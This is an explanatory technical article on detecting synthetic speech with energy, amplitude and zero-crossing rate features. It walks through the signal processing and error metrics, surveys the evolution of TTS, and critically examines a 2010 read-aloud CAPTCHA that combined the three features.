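# Detecting synthetic speech with energy, amplitude and zero-crossing rate, and why these features weaken against modern text-to-speech

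## Natural speech, synthetic speech and the task of telling them apart

Synthetic speech detection is the task of deciding whether a recording contains a human voice or a machine-generated one. Machine-generated speech usually comes from text-to-speech (TTS) software, which turns written text into a speech waveform. Some early detectors cut the recording into frames, usually 10 to 30 milliseconds long, and computed only three numbers for each: the short-time energy and the average amplitude, which both measure the strength of the signal, and the zero-crossing rate, which measures how often the waveform changes sign. Whether these features can separate human from synthetic speech, and whether they will keep doing so as synthesisers improve, depends on the properties of the speech signal and on how machines have produced it.

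### Speech as a sequence of numbers

Sound is a variation in air pressure. A microphone turns it into an electrical signal, and a converter measures that signal at regular intervals and stores each measurement as a number, called a sample. The sampling rate is the number of samples per second. According to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), telephone speech usually has 8,000 samples per second (8 kHz) and microphone speech often has 16,000. A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, one in its positive half and one in its negative half, so an 8 kHz recording keeps nothing above 4 kHz. Vowels survive this fairly well. *Waveform*, a chapter of an open textbook from Aalto University, explains that the hiss of an "s" suffers because much of its energy lies above 4 kHz.

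Each sample is typically a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. Zero stands for normal atmospheric pressure, positive values for compressed air and negative values for thinned air. The scale is relative, so the same words produce larger numbers when the speaker leans towards the microphone. At 16 kHz, a three-second sentence becomes 48,000 integers and a 20-millisecond frame holds 320. The format is still in use. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) report in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* that contestants in the 2026 audio deepfake task of ImageCLEF, a yearly evaluation campaign, received their human recordings as 16-bit, single-channel files at 16 kHz.

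### Voiced, unvoiced and silent speech

A stretch of speech is in one of three states, and energy and zero-crossing rate largely reflect which one. In voiced sounds, the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate as air passes through them. All English vowels are voiced, and so are consonants such as "b", "m" and "z". The vibration gives the waveform a regular, repeating shape. In one vowel that Jurafsky and Martin print, the pattern repeats ten times in 38.75 milliseconds, or about 258 times a second. Vowels are also long and relatively loud.

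In unvoiced sounds, the vocal folds stay apart. The sound comes from air rushing through a narrow gap, as in fricatives such as "s" and "f", or bursting out after a blockage, as in "t". The waveform is irregular, usually weaker than in voiced sounds, and swings back and forth much faster. According to Aalto University's *Zero-crossing rate*, an unvoiced fricative can cross zero 3,000 times a second, or about 60 times in a 20-millisecond frame. A pure 100 Hz tone crosses zero four times in the same frame.

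Silence is the third state, and it occurs inside words as well as between them. A speaker closes the lips twice to say "baby", and each closure leaves a short, nearly silent gap before the lips release the "b". In a real recording, the samples in such a gap are small but seldom exactly zero, because the room and the microphone add noise.

A single frame of speech can contain both voiced and unvoiced sound. In a "z", the vocal folds vibrate while the air hisses, and a frame can begin in the "sh" of "she" and end in the vowel. A detector that works on short frames processes many such mixed frames in every sentence.

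### How synthesisers have produced speech

Concatenative synthesis builds speech from recordings. Voice actors record a large amount of material, developers store it as units ranging from single sounds to whole sentences, and the software joins the units that match a given text. The result is intelligible and keeps the actor's timbre, but stress and emotion do not run smoothly across the joins (Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis*). Listeners could often hear the joins, and large changes to a unit's pitch or length added further artefacts (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*). The waveform inside an unaltered unit is a human recording, so a detector must look for unnatural features in the joins, the rhythm and melody of the sentence, or the effects of the software's processing.

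Statistical parametric synthesis generates speech from a statistical model instead of stored waveforms. The model, typically a hidden Markov model (a chain of states, each with its own distribution of sounds), learns from recordings how pitch, the shape of the spectrum and the share of noise in the voice vary. To produce speech, the system analyses the text, predicts these parameters frame by frame and passes them to a vocoder, which turns them into a waveform. Such systems were used in navigation devices and call centres. Because the model predicted average values, the speech varied less than natural speech and had what Sun and colleagues describe as a flat timbre and restrained dynamics. Tan and colleagues add that the audio could be muffled, buzzing or noisy, and that people could easily tell it from a recording.

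Neural networks then took over both stages of synthesis. WaveNet, which Google introduced in 2016, generated waveforms directly. Tacotron, from 2017, predicted a spectrogram, a picture of how the energy at each frequency changes over time, directly from written characters. In the design that became common, a neural acoustic model turns text into a mel spectrogram, and a neural vocoder turns the mel spectrogram into sound. A mel spectrogram spaces its frequencies roughly as people hear them. The usual conversion from a frequency *f* in hertz to mels is *m* = 1127 ln(1 + *f*/700), which gives the range from 0 to 1,000 Hz about 1,000 mels and the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz only about 690. Early neural systems were slow and sometimes skipped or repeated words on long inputs, but they captured natural melody and the way neighbouring sounds blend far better than the statistical models had, because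 they learned to reproduce detailed acoustic descriptions of human recordings.

Current systems clone a voice from a few seconds of speech without further training on that speaker, which is called zero-shot cloning. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) openly released F5-TTS, which takes a short reference clip, its transcript and the new text. It estimates the length of the new speech from the ratio of characters in the two texts. A model trained with flow matching then turns random noise, over a series of steps, into a mel spectrogram that continues the reference clip and fits the new text. The system discards the reference portion, and a vocoder converts the rest to audio. The training data came to about 95,000 hours of English and Chinese speech.

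CosyVoice 3, from Alibaba, adds a stage in which a language model first converts the sentence into speech tokens, discrete codes for short stretches of sound, at 25 per second. A flow-matching model and a vocoder then turn the tokens into audio. In *CosyVoice 3*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) expanded the training data from ten thousand hours to one million, covering nine languages and 18 Chinese dialects and accents. Both systems remain in use as points of comparison, though newer ones have passed them in scale. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba trained a successor on more than five million hours, and it too clones from three seconds of audio. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) compares systems by word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the output. On a standard cloning benchmark, the rate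 is 2.92% for dots.tts and 3.06% for CosyVoice 3.

These systems imitate some kinds of speech better than others. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, compared Qwen3-TTS, F5-TTS and two other cloning systems on read, meeting, emotional and air-traffic-control speech. The kind of speech explained four times more of the variance in the results than the choice of system did. A detector's success against modern TTS therefore depends a good deal on the kind of speech in the clips.

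### Where the question arises

Automatic detection matters more now that listeners can no longer reliably tell a synthetic voice by ear. Sun and colleagues cite a large online experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted fakes about 73% of the time. In another study, which used clones from a commercial system, people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

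Websites can use a synthetic speech detector in a CAPTCHA, an automatic test that people pass easily and programs are supposed to fail. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (Guerar, Verderame and colleagues, 2021) explains that sites use these tests to stop bots from registering thousands of accounts, buying up tickets or sending spam. Most ask the visitor to recognise something, such as distorted letters or digits obscured by noise. *An audio CAPTCHA to distinguish humans from computers* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2013) describes a CAPTCHA from 2010 that instead asks the visitor to read a sentence aloud and judges the sound of the voice.

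Money is often at stake when synthetic speech is used on the telephone. In 2019 fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice and got a British energy company to transfer $243,000. Synthetic speech has also been used in politics. In 2024 robocalls imitating President Biden's voice reached voters during the US primaries. Traces of synthesis are harder to find on a telephone line because it carries nothing above 4,000 Hz.

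Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. It is stricter than a CAPTCHA, which can accept any living person. An attacker could use a good clone of a customer's voice to impersonate them to a bank that verifies customers this way. In its ethics statement, the *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which introduces another cloning system, lists spoofing of speaker verification as a possible misuse. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2015 through ASVspoof, a series of public challenges with shared datasets.

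An attacker can also play back a recording of the real person instead of synthesizing their voice. This attack, called replay, is a separate detection problem. The recorded voice is human, so a detector that looks for traces of synthesis will find none. Any evidence comes from the loudspeaker, the room and the second pass through a microphone. The ASVspoof challenges therefore treat replay as "physical access" and synthetic or converted speech, which reaches the system as a digital signal, as "logical access". A test that picks a random sentence makes replay difficult, because the attacker would need a recording of that sentence. Synthesis software can speak any sentence on demand, and energy, amplitude and zero-crossing rate were meant to detect synthetic speech.

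### How to count the errors

A detector of this kind gives each clip a score and compares the score with a threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, a high score means "synthetic", and someone tests the detector on ten human and ten synthetic clips. The human clips score 5, 9, 12, 16, 21, 24, 30, 38, 47 and 62. The synthetic clips score 33, 41, 52, 58, 66, 70, 75, 81, 88 and 94. The two groups overlap, so no threshold sorts all twenty correctly.

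One human clip scores 62, above the threshold of 50, so the false rejection rate, the share of human recordings that the detector classes as synthetic, is 10%. Eight of the ten synthetic clips also score above 50, so the detection rate, the share of synthetic recordings that it classes as synthetic, is 80%. The pass rate, the share of synthetic recordings that it accepts as human, is one minus the detection rate, or 20%.

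| Threshold | False rejection rate | Detection rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 45 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 50 | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| 65 | 0% | 60% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold catches more synthetic clips but also rejects more human ones. At a threshold of 45, the false rejection rate and the pass rate are both 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. The EER lets researchers compare detectors without first agreeing on a threshold. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and one that guesses at random has an EER of 50%. The EER does not describe how a detector performs at the threshold its operator chose. With ten clips in each group, a single clip also changes either rate by ten percentage points.

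These rates often go by other names. Gao and colleagues call the false rejection rate the "misjudgment rate" and the detection rate the "recognition rate". One error rate alone can be very misleading. The 2026 ImageCLEF entry by Kim and colleagues detected every fake that the other participants had submitted, but it also classed 11.25% of a held-out set of real recordings as fake.

An EER also depends on both the detector and the dataset. In *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) cite AASIST, a neural detector that had an EER of 0.83% on the 2019 ASVspoof test data but 34.8% on a collection of real deepfakes from the internet.

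## How energy, average amplitude and zero-crossing rate are computed

The detector reduces a recording's samples to three numbers. It splits the recording into frames, weights the samples in each frame, calculates the frame's energy, average amplitude and zero-crossing rate, and combines the results from all the frames.

### Cutting the recording into frames

A sentence contains many different sounds, so a single measurement over the whole sentence describes none of them well. Aalto University's *Short-time analysis of speech and audio signals* explains that most analysis tools assume a signal's character stays the same, while speech changes almost constantly. Analysts therefore usually cut the recording into frames so short that the sound hardly changes within each one, and the textbook recommends 20 to 30 milliseconds. Sounds such as "t" and "p" are an exception, because their burst starts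 so suddenly that the sound changes abruptly within any frame around it.

Pitch limits how short a frame can be. The vocal folds vibrate roughly 80 to 400 times a second, so one cycle can last 12.5 milliseconds. A frame shorter than a cycle may fall on its strong or weak part, so the measured energy jumps from frame to frame even when the voice is steady. In the lecture slides *Extraction of Features*, Zheng-Hua Tan therefore recommends a frame longer than one pitch period and shorter than one speech sound. Atal and Rabiner (1976) nevertheless used frames of only 10 milliseconds in *A Pattern Recognition Approach to Voiced-Unvoiced-Silence Classification with Applications to Speech Recognition*, because they wanted to follow fast changes and longer frames mix voiced and unvoiced sound.

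Frames usually overlap. The frame shift is the distance from the start of one frame to the start of the next. Gao and colleagues, whose read-aloud CAPTCHA relied on the three features, used 20-millisecond frames and a shift of half a frame. Every sample except those at the two ends of the recording then belongs to two frames, and a sound cut in two by the edge of one frame lies near the middle of another. According to Aalto University's *Windowing*, this half-frame overlap is the most common choice. The textbook also gives the relation between the number of frames *K* and the length of the signal:

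signal length = (*K* − 1) × frame shift + frame length

Three seconds of speech at 16 kHz, split into 320-sample frames with a shift of 160 samples, gives *K* = 299 frames. Computing three features per frame reduces the 48,000 samples to 897 numbers.

### The Hamming window

Cutting a frame out of a longer signal creates abrupt edges. A program that analyses the frame on its own treats it as sound that begins and stops at full strength, and these jumps add frequencies that the speaker never produced. To soften them, the program multiplies the samples by a window function, a set of weights that fall towards both ends of the frame. The Hamming window is a common one. For a frame of *N* samples, numbered from 0 to *N* − 1, its weights are

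*w*(*n*) = 0.54 − 0.46 cos(2π*n*/(*N* − 1))

The weight is 0.08 at the first and last samples, where the cosine is 1, and rises to 1 in the middle, where the cosine is −1.

The window weights affect a spectrum much more than they affect the three features. They average 0.54, so the window reduces the amplitude sum of a steady sound to about 54% of its value. Energy is reduced to about 40%, the average of the squared weights. Both reductions apply equally to human and synthetic clips, so a threshold chosen on windowed data already accounts for them. The zero-crossing rate does not change, because every weight is positive and multiplying a sample by a positive number keeps its sign.

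Overlapping the frames evens out the weighting of samples for average amplitude, but only partly for energy. With a half-frame shift, a sample's weights in its two frames add up to almost exactly 1.08 wherever it lies. The squared weights, which apply to energy, add up to between 0.58 and 1.01, depending on the sample's position. A short click therefore adds about 1.7 times as much to the total energy in the middle of a frame as it does a quarter of the way through.

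Gao and colleagues set the window to 50 samples, which they describe as half a frame, but they give no sampling rate, so the window's real length is uncertain. If a frame lasts 20 milliseconds, 100 samples per frame implies a sampling rate of 5 kHz, lower than that of a telephone call. At 16 kHz, 50 samples last only about 3 milliseconds, less than one vocal-fold cycle of most voices.

### The three formulas

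Let *s*(*n*) be sample number *n* of a frame, after windowing. The sums run over all the samples in the frame.

Short-time energy: *E* = Σ *s*(*n*)²

Average amplitude: *M* = Σ |*s*(*n*)|

Zero-crossing rate: *Z* = ½ Σ |sgn *s*(*n*) − sgn *s*(*n* − 1)|

The function sgn gives +1 for a sample of zero or more and −1 for a negative one. If two neighbouring samples have opposite signs, their sgn values differ by 2, which the formula halves to add 1 to the count. If the signs are the same, the pair adds nothing. For the first sample of a frame, the formula uses the last sample before the frame.

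Authors define these features slightly differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Gao and colleagues call *M* an average although their formula only sums the values. The zero-crossing formula in Aalto University's textbook omits the factor ½, which doubles every count. *Distinguishing Parkinson's Patients Using Voice-Based Feature Extraction and Classification* (2025) divides the number of crossings by the number of samples and measures strength by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared sample. Rabiner and Schafer (2007), in *Introduction to Digital Speech Processing*, apply the window to the crossings instead of the samples, so a crossing in the middle of the frame counts for more than one at its edge.

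### One frame by hand

The eight-sample frame 3, 5, 2, −1, −4, −2, 1, 3, with no window applied, is far too short for real use but shows the arithmetic. Its energy is the sum of the squares, 9 + 25 + 4 + 1 + 16 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 69. The absolute values add up to 21. The sign changes twice, between 2 and −1 and between −2 and 1.

| Frame | Energy | Amplitude sum | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original samples | 69 | 21 | 2 |
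| Volume doubled | 276 | 42 | 2 |
| Constant 5 added to every sample | 339 | 47 | 0 |
| Hamming window applied | 20.6 | 9.3 | 2 |
| Same samples in another order | 69 | 21 | 6 |

The new order in the last row is 3, −1, 5, −4, 2, −2, 3, 1. Energy and average amplitude depend only on which values occur in the frame. The zero-crossing rate also depends on their order, so it is the only one of the three features that carries information about frequency.

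### Volume, offset and noise

Doubling the volume doubles the amplitude sum and quadruples the energy. Both features therefore depend on how close the speaker is to the microphone and on the equipment settings. Atal and Rabiner name the sensitivity of the microphone, the amplifiers and the analogue-to-digital converter as influences on energy. The number of zero crossings does not change with volume.

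Scaling every recording to the same peak level raises the background noise of quiet talkers along with their voices. When Atal and Rabiner scaled their speech this way, the pauses of quiet talkers had much more energy than the pauses in their classifier's training data, and the classifier often labelled these pauses as voiced speech.

An offset is a constant added to every sample, for instance by a fault in the recording equipment. In the example, an offset of 5 lifts the whole waveform above zero and removes both crossings. Offsets affect the count most in quiet passages. An offset of 50 has little effect in a vowel that swings between −5,000 and 5,000, but it removes every crossing from a pause in which the noise stays between −20 and 20. Aalto University's textbook recommends subtracting the mean of each segment before counting. Subtracting the shifted frame's mean, 5.875, restores both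 crossings. Atal and Rabiner instead filtered out everything below about 200 Hz, which removes low-frequency hum as well as a constant offset.

Noise affects the zero-crossing rate far more than it affects energy or average amplitude. A pure 200 Hz tone completes four cycles in a 20-millisecond frame and crosses zero 8 times. In white noise, each sample is independent of the last, so two neighbouring samples have opposite signs half the time. A frame of 320 samples at 16 kHz therefore has about 160 crossings, usually within about 9 of that number. Adding white noise with a tenth of the tone's power raises the energy by 10% and the amplitude sum by about 2.5%, but it raises the number of crossings from 8 to about 27. Near each zero, the tone changes by only 8% of its peak value from one sample to the next, so even weak noise can push several samples to the other side of zero.

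During a pause, even faint background noise determines the zero-crossing count. Atal and Rabiner therefore warn that the zero-crossing rate of silence varies considerably from one room to another. The count also depends on the sampling rate. At 8 kHz, a 20-millisecond frame has half as many samples as at 16 kHz, so white noise gives about 80 crossings instead of 160, while the tone still gives 8.

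### What the features distinguish within speech

Engineers adopted these features because they help distinguish voiced speech, unvoiced speech and silence. Atal and Rabiner measured them on about six seconds of speech from each of four speakers, two men and two women, in a soundproof booth. At 10,000 samples per second, each 10-millisecond frame held 100 samples. The average number of zero crossings per frame was 12.8 for voiced speech, 25.7 for silence and 49.9 for unvoiced speech. Mean log energy was 50.6 dB for voiced speech, 23.4 dB for unvoiced speech and 10.8 dB for silence.

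The averages are far apart, but individual frames overlap. Atal and Rabiner then classified 551 frames of new speech, recorded in an anechoic chamber, using one measurement at a time. With energy alone, the classifier made 49 errors. It never confused voiced speech with silence, but it confused voiced with unvoiced speech 38 times. With the zero-crossing rate alone, it made 121 errors, of which only 10 were between voiced and unvoiced speech. The other 111 were between speech and silence, which has zero-crossing counts between those of voiced and unvoiced speech. In 77 of these, the classifier mistook speech for silence. The two features therefore complement each other. With three more measurements added, errors fell to 19, most of them in frames that straddled two kinds of sound.

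These results came from very clean recordings. *Evaluation of a Statistical Approach to Voiced-Unvoiced-Silence Analysis for Telephone-Quality Speech* (1977) reports that accuracy fell considerably when researchers at Bell Labs tried the method on telephone speech. The paper attributes the loss to the set of measurements used, not to the statistical method. Telephone lines remove the high frequencies where unvoiced sounds are strongest, which reduces the difference in zero-crossing rate between voiced and unvoiced sounds.

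Another classic use is finding where speech starts and ends. Lawrence Rabiner and Marvin Sambur of Bell Labs published a method in *An Algorithm for Determining the Endpoints of Isolated Utterances* (1975), and the University of Sheffield's teaching demonstration *Isolated Word Endpoint Detection* describes the steps. The program computes two energy thresholds and one zero-crossing rate threshold, and it needs 100 milliseconds without speech at the start of the recording. It moves forward until the energy exceeds the upper threshold, which should happen only in speech. Then it moves back to where the energy falls below the lower threshold and marks a provisional start.

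A word such as "four" begins with a weak "f", a hiss whose energy may not rise above the noise. The program therefore checks the 250 milliseconds before the provisional start, which it located from energy. If the zero-crossing rate exceeds its threshold at least three times there, the program moves the start back to the first of those points. It finds the end of the word in the same way.

Both applications separate one kind of sound from another inside a recording. A detector of synthetic speech cannot use the same contrast, because a synthetic voice also produces vowels, hisses and pauses. It depends on smaller differences between human and synthetic recordings, either in the feature values for the same kinds of sound or in how much of each kind the recordings contain.

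### Why energy and amplitude nearly duplicate each other

Energy and average amplitude both add up the sizes of the samples, but energy squares them first. Columbia University's teaching page *Time-Domain Processing* calls the information in the two equivalent. Both were computed partly for practical reasons. Gao and colleagues point out that squares easily overflow in fixed-point arithmetic, in which numbers have a fixed number of digits. The square of the largest 16-bit sample is about 1.07 billion, so the sum of two such squares exceeds what a signed 32-bit integer can hold. The absolute values of a whole 320-sample frame add up to 10.5 million at most, which fits easily.

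Energy is roughly the square of the amplitude sum multiplied by a fixed number, because the ratio *N* × *E* / *M*² does not change with volume and varies little compared with the range of energies in speech. The ratio is π²/8, or about 1.23, for a pure tone and π/2, or about 1.57, for Gaussian noise, whose samples follow a bell curve. The frame worked out by hand gives 1.25. A tone and a noise frame with the same amplitude sum therefore differ in energy by a factor of less than 1.3, while voiced and unvoiced speech in Atal and Rabiner's data differ by 27 decibels, a factor of about 500.

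The ratio of energy to average amplitude varies with how spiky the waveform is, because squaring gives more weight to a few large samples than to many moderate ones. A detector that uses both features can pick up this difference, but it is a small part of what either feature measures.

### The link to the spectrum

A spectrum shows how the power of a sound is distributed over its frequencies. For a single frame, the discrete Fourier transform computes it by splitting the *N* samples into waves that complete 0, 1, 2 or more whole cycles within the frame. It returns *N* values *S*(*k*), whose squared sizes measure the power of these waves. Parseval's theorem connects them to the energy:

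Σ *s*(*n*)² = (1/*N*) Σ |*S*(*k*)|²

Energy is therefore the sum of the power spectrum, apart from a constant factor. In the eight-sample frame, the squared sizes are 49 for the constant part, 456.3 for the wave with one cycle, 34 for two cycles, 3.7 for three and 9 for four. They add up to 552, and dividing by eight gives 69, the energy found by hand. The wave with one cycle accounts for 83% of the total and crosses zero twice, as the frame does.

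Unlike energy, the zero-crossing rate depends on how a signal's total energy is spread over the frequencies. Rabiner and Schafer call it "a crude frequency analyzer". It measures the frequency of a pure tone exactly, because a tone of frequency *F* sampled at a rate *R* has 2*F*/*R* crossings per sample. *Classification of Vehicles Based on Audio Signals using Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2018), a study of engine and road sounds that also uses energy and zero crossings, gives this formula and describes the measurement as much less precise for sounds with many frequencies.

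For one class of signals, probability theory gives the expected count. In a stationary Gaussian signal, the samples jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution that does not change over time. Suppose its mean is zero, and let ρ be the correlation between neighbouring samples, which is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. The chance that the sign changes from one sample to the next is then

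*P* = arccos(ρ)/π

*Random real zeroes* (2010), a set of lecture notes from Tel Aviv University, states this result as an exercise. A short geometric proof uses a random point from a round Gaussian cloud centred on the origin of a plane, so that every direction is equally likely, and two axes through the origin at an angle φ, where cos φ = ρ. The point's projections onto the axes are two Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ, like the two neighbouring samples. They have opposite signs only when the point falls into one of two opposite wedges, each with angle φ. The wedges cover 2φ of the full circle's 2π, so the probability of opposite signs is φ/π.

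The formula agrees with both earlier examples. In white noise, neighbouring samples are unrelated, so ρ is 0, arccos(ρ) is a right angle and *P* is one half, which gives 160 crossings in 320 samples. A 200 Hz tone moves through 4.5 degrees of its cycle from one sample to the next at 16 kHz. The correlation is cos 4.5°, or 0.997, and *P* is 4.5/180, or 0.025, which gives 8 crossings. (A tone becomes Gaussian if its phase and strength vary at random in a suitable way, and neither affects how often it crosses zero.)

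Real speech is not Gaussian noise, but the formula still comes close. Atal and Rabiner measured both the correlation between neighbouring samples and the zero crossings, so their averages can be used to test the formula.

| | Silence | Unvoiced | Voiced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of neighbouring samples | 0.649 | 0.007 | 0.881 |
| Crossings per 100 samples, from the formula | 27.5 | 49.8 | 15.7 |
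| Crossings per 100 samples, as counted | 25.7 | 49.9 | 12.8 |

The largest gap is in voiced speech, whose waveform repeats a pattern instead of varying at random. Within each class, too, frames with a higher correlation had fewer crossings, and this relationship was very strong. Aalto University's textbook recommends using the correlation instead of the count. The correlation takes about the same amount of computation, works on shorter segments and can take any value between −1 and 1, while a count is always a whole number.

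The zero-crossing count depends on how the signal's power is distributed across frequencies. Each frequency component advances by a fixed angle from one sample to the next, and the correlation ρ is the average cosine of these angles, weighted by the power at each frequency. Low frequencies advance by small angles, which keeps ρ near 1 and crossings rare, while high frequencies lower ρ and raise the count.

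As the sampling gets finer, the result approaches Rice's formula, which the engineer Stephen Rice published in 1944 and the mathematician Mark Kac had found independently a year earlier. For a stationary Gaussian signal, the expected number of crossings per second is twice the root-mean-square frequency, which is the square root of the power-weighted average of the squared frequencies. A 200 Hz tone gives 400 crossings a second, or 8 in 20 milliseconds. White noise limited to frequencies below 8,000 Hz has a root-mean-square frequency of about 4,620 Hz, which gives 185 crossings in 20 milliseconds. The sampled count was only 160 because it misses both crossings when the wave crosses zero twice between two samples. Faint hiss raises the rate so much because the frequencies are squared, so a little power at a high frequency has a large effect on the average.

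Many different spectra produce the same three values. At a 16 kHz sampling rate, random noise in a narrow band around 2,000 Hz advances by about 45 degrees per sample, so it averages 80 zero crossings per frame. A mix of low rumble around 500 Hz, with 72% of the power, and hiss around 4,000 Hz, with 28%, also averages 80. If both signals are Gaussian and have the same total power, their average energy and amplitude are equal too. A listener would easily tell them apart, since one sounds like a rough whistle and the other like a rumble with hiss. Each feature reduces the whole spectrum to one number, and energy and amplitude carry nearly the same information.

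The average count also does not show whether crossings are evenly spaced or clustered. A 2,000 Hz tone has 80 crossings in every frame, whereas noise around 2,000 Hz averages 80 but varies somewhat from frame to frame. Rawat, Morone and colleagues (2026), who derived exact formulas for the variance of the number of crossings, describe the mean rate as a coarse summary because it does not depend on how the signal is correlated over longer stretches of time.

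### From frames to one value per recording

A detector that classifies a whole recording must combine hundreds of frame values into a few. The simplest ways are to add them, average them or measure how much they vary.

A sum over frames grows with the length of the recording. With 20-millisecond frames and a 10-millisecond shift, a three-second clip has 299 frames and a six-second clip has 599. If both average 60 crossings per frame, the sums are 17,940 and 35,940, even for the same kind of speech. A threshold on the sum therefore partly separates recordings by length. In the CAPTCHA tested by Gao and colleagues, sentences had 8 to 20 words, and participants took from less than 6 seconds to nearly 18 to read them.

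Taking the mean energy removes the effect of a recording's length, but the result depends on how much of the recording is silent. Adding one second of near-silence to three seconds of speech lowers the mean by about a quarter and leaves the sum almost unchanged. Quiet sounds also have little effect on the mean. If 30% of the frames are unvoiced and each has about a five-hundredth of the energy of a voiced frame, they contribute less than 0.1% of the total. Atal and Rabiner took the logarithm of each frame's energy, which gives quiet and loud frames comparable influence.

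The spread, usually the standard deviation, is the typical distance of the frame values from their mean. Four frames with energies of 50, 50, 50 and 50 have the same mean as four frames with 95, 5, 95 and 5, but the first set has a standard deviation of 0 and the second 45. Speech that alternates strongly between loud vowels and quiet consonants has a larger spread than flat, monotonous speech. Doubling the volume quadruples the spread of the plain energies, but if the logarithm is taken first, it adds about 6 decibels to every frame and leaves the spread unchanged. Background noise still reduces the spread, because it raises the quietest frames and hardly affects the loud ones.

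Gao and colleagues do not explain how they combined frame values into a value for each recording, and the thresholds they print for each feature cannot all come from their formulas. The lowest threshold for the zero-crossing rate is 4.1 × 10²². A count of sign changes cannot exceed the number of samples, and a recording with that many samples at 16 kHz would last about 80 billion years. The energy and amplitude thresholds are also inconsistent with each other. For any set of samples, the energy is at most the square of the amplitude sum, as with 69 and 21² = 441 in the worked frame. No human recording in their experiment exceeded an amplitude value of about 14.4 million, so none should have had an energy above 2.1 × 10¹⁴. Yet 19% of the human recordings exceeded an energy of 4.6 × 10¹⁴. Adding up the frame energies but averaging the frame amplitudes would explain this mismatch, though not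 the size of the zero-crossing values.

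## Combining the three features into one score: the read-aloud CAPTCHA of 2010

A detector has to turn the three feature values for each recording into a decision. Gao and colleagues used a weighted sum to do this in a CAPTCHA they presented in July 2010 at a conference on electronic commerce and security in Guangzhou, China.

Audio CAPTCHAs gave blind users an alternative to distorted letters, but the ones in use at the time were hard for people and fairly easy for programs. Gao and colleagues cite an attack that solved samples from popular websites with up to 71% accuracy. In *Verifying Human Users in Speech-Based Interactions* (University of Toronto, 2011), Shirali-Shahreza, Ganjali and Balakrishnan cite a user study in which people solved only about 40% of such tests at the first attempt. Both groups therefore had the visitor speak, and each described its system as the first to use the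 weaknesses of synthetic speech in this way, though the Guangzhou paper came out a year earlier.

### The test and its score

The visitor sees a sentence of 8 to 20 words, which the program picks at random from a collection of books, and reads it into a microphone. The program computes energy, average amplitude and zero-crossing rate from the recording and normalises them, which means that it rescales them to a common range. With *E*, *M* and *Z* as the normalised values, the score is

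*V* = *aE* + *bM* + *cZ*

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. If *V* is higher than a threshold *V*′, the program treats the visitor as a bot. Since all the weights are zero or positive, a higher value of any feature can only make a recording look more synthetic. The rule therefore works only if the synthesiser produces higher values than people do.

The rule also has no lower limit, so a nearly silent recording counts as human because its energy and amplitude are almost zero and its score is very low.

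Gao and colleagues do not describe a step that checks which words the visitor said. Without one, the random sentence gives no protection against replay, because an attacker could submit any recording of a human voice. The Toronto system checks the words by aligning the answer with the expected sequence of speech sounds and measuring how well they match. At one threshold, it accepted more than 98% of correct sentences and less than 1% of incorrect ones.

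### How Gao and colleagues chose the weights

Ten computer science students, six of them women, supplied the human speech. They were 23 to 27 years old, and each made ten attempts with a new sentence every time, giving 100 recordings. The synthetic speech came from Microsoft Speech SDK 5.1, a toolkit for Windows developers. Microsoft's download page, *Speech SDK 5.1* (2024), lists speech engines for US English and Simplified Chinese and supported systems from Windows 98 to Windows XP. Gao and colleagues do not name the voice they used.

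The number of synthetic clips is also unclear. The text mentions "100 samples" from people and software together, but the students alone account for 100. The detection rates include odd-numbered percentages such as 79% and 97%, which 50 clips could not produce, so the simplest reading is that there were 100 synthetic clips.

Gao and colleagues wanted a false rejection rate below 10% and a detection rate above 90%. No single feature met both targets, although the zero-crossing rate came very close, with rates of 10% and 95%. They then tried different combinations of weights and thresholds and reported seven of them.

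| Detection rate | False rejection rate | Amplitude weight *b* | Energy weight *a* | Zero-crossing weight *c* | Threshold *V*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 91% | 21% | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.015 |
| **97%** | **3%** | **0.98** | **0.01** | **0.01** | **0.01** |
| 96% | 34% | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 91% | 79% | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 95% | 14% | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
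| 95% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

They chose the combination in bold. The weights in the first row add up to 0.98 instead of 1, which is probably a misprint.

The table does not show which weights are best, because each row has only one threshold. In the fifth row, the zero-crossing rate has 69% of the weight, and the combined score rejected 79% of the human recordings. The zero-crossing rate alone, with a suitable threshold, rejected only 10% of them and still detected 95% of the synthetic clips, so the fifth row's threshold of 0.03 was probably far too low for its weights.

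Gao and colleagues measured the 3% and 97% on the same recordings they used to choose the weights. If the weights vary in steps of 0.01, there are 5,151 combinations that add up to 1, and each can have many thresholds. The best result from such a large search usually overstates somewhat how well the method would do on new recordings, because some settings happen to suit the recordings used. Three rejections in 100 attempts are also compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5% (95% confidence interval).

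### Results with new speakers

Gao and colleagues tested the same settings on new recordings. Fifty students made ten attempts each, and the detector wrongly rejected 4% of the attempts. It also detected 96 of 100 new clips from the Microsoft synthesiser. Both results are only one percentage point worse than on the tuning data, so the weights also work for speakers other than the first ten students. The test is weaker evidence about synthetic speech, because the new clips came from the same software as the old ones.

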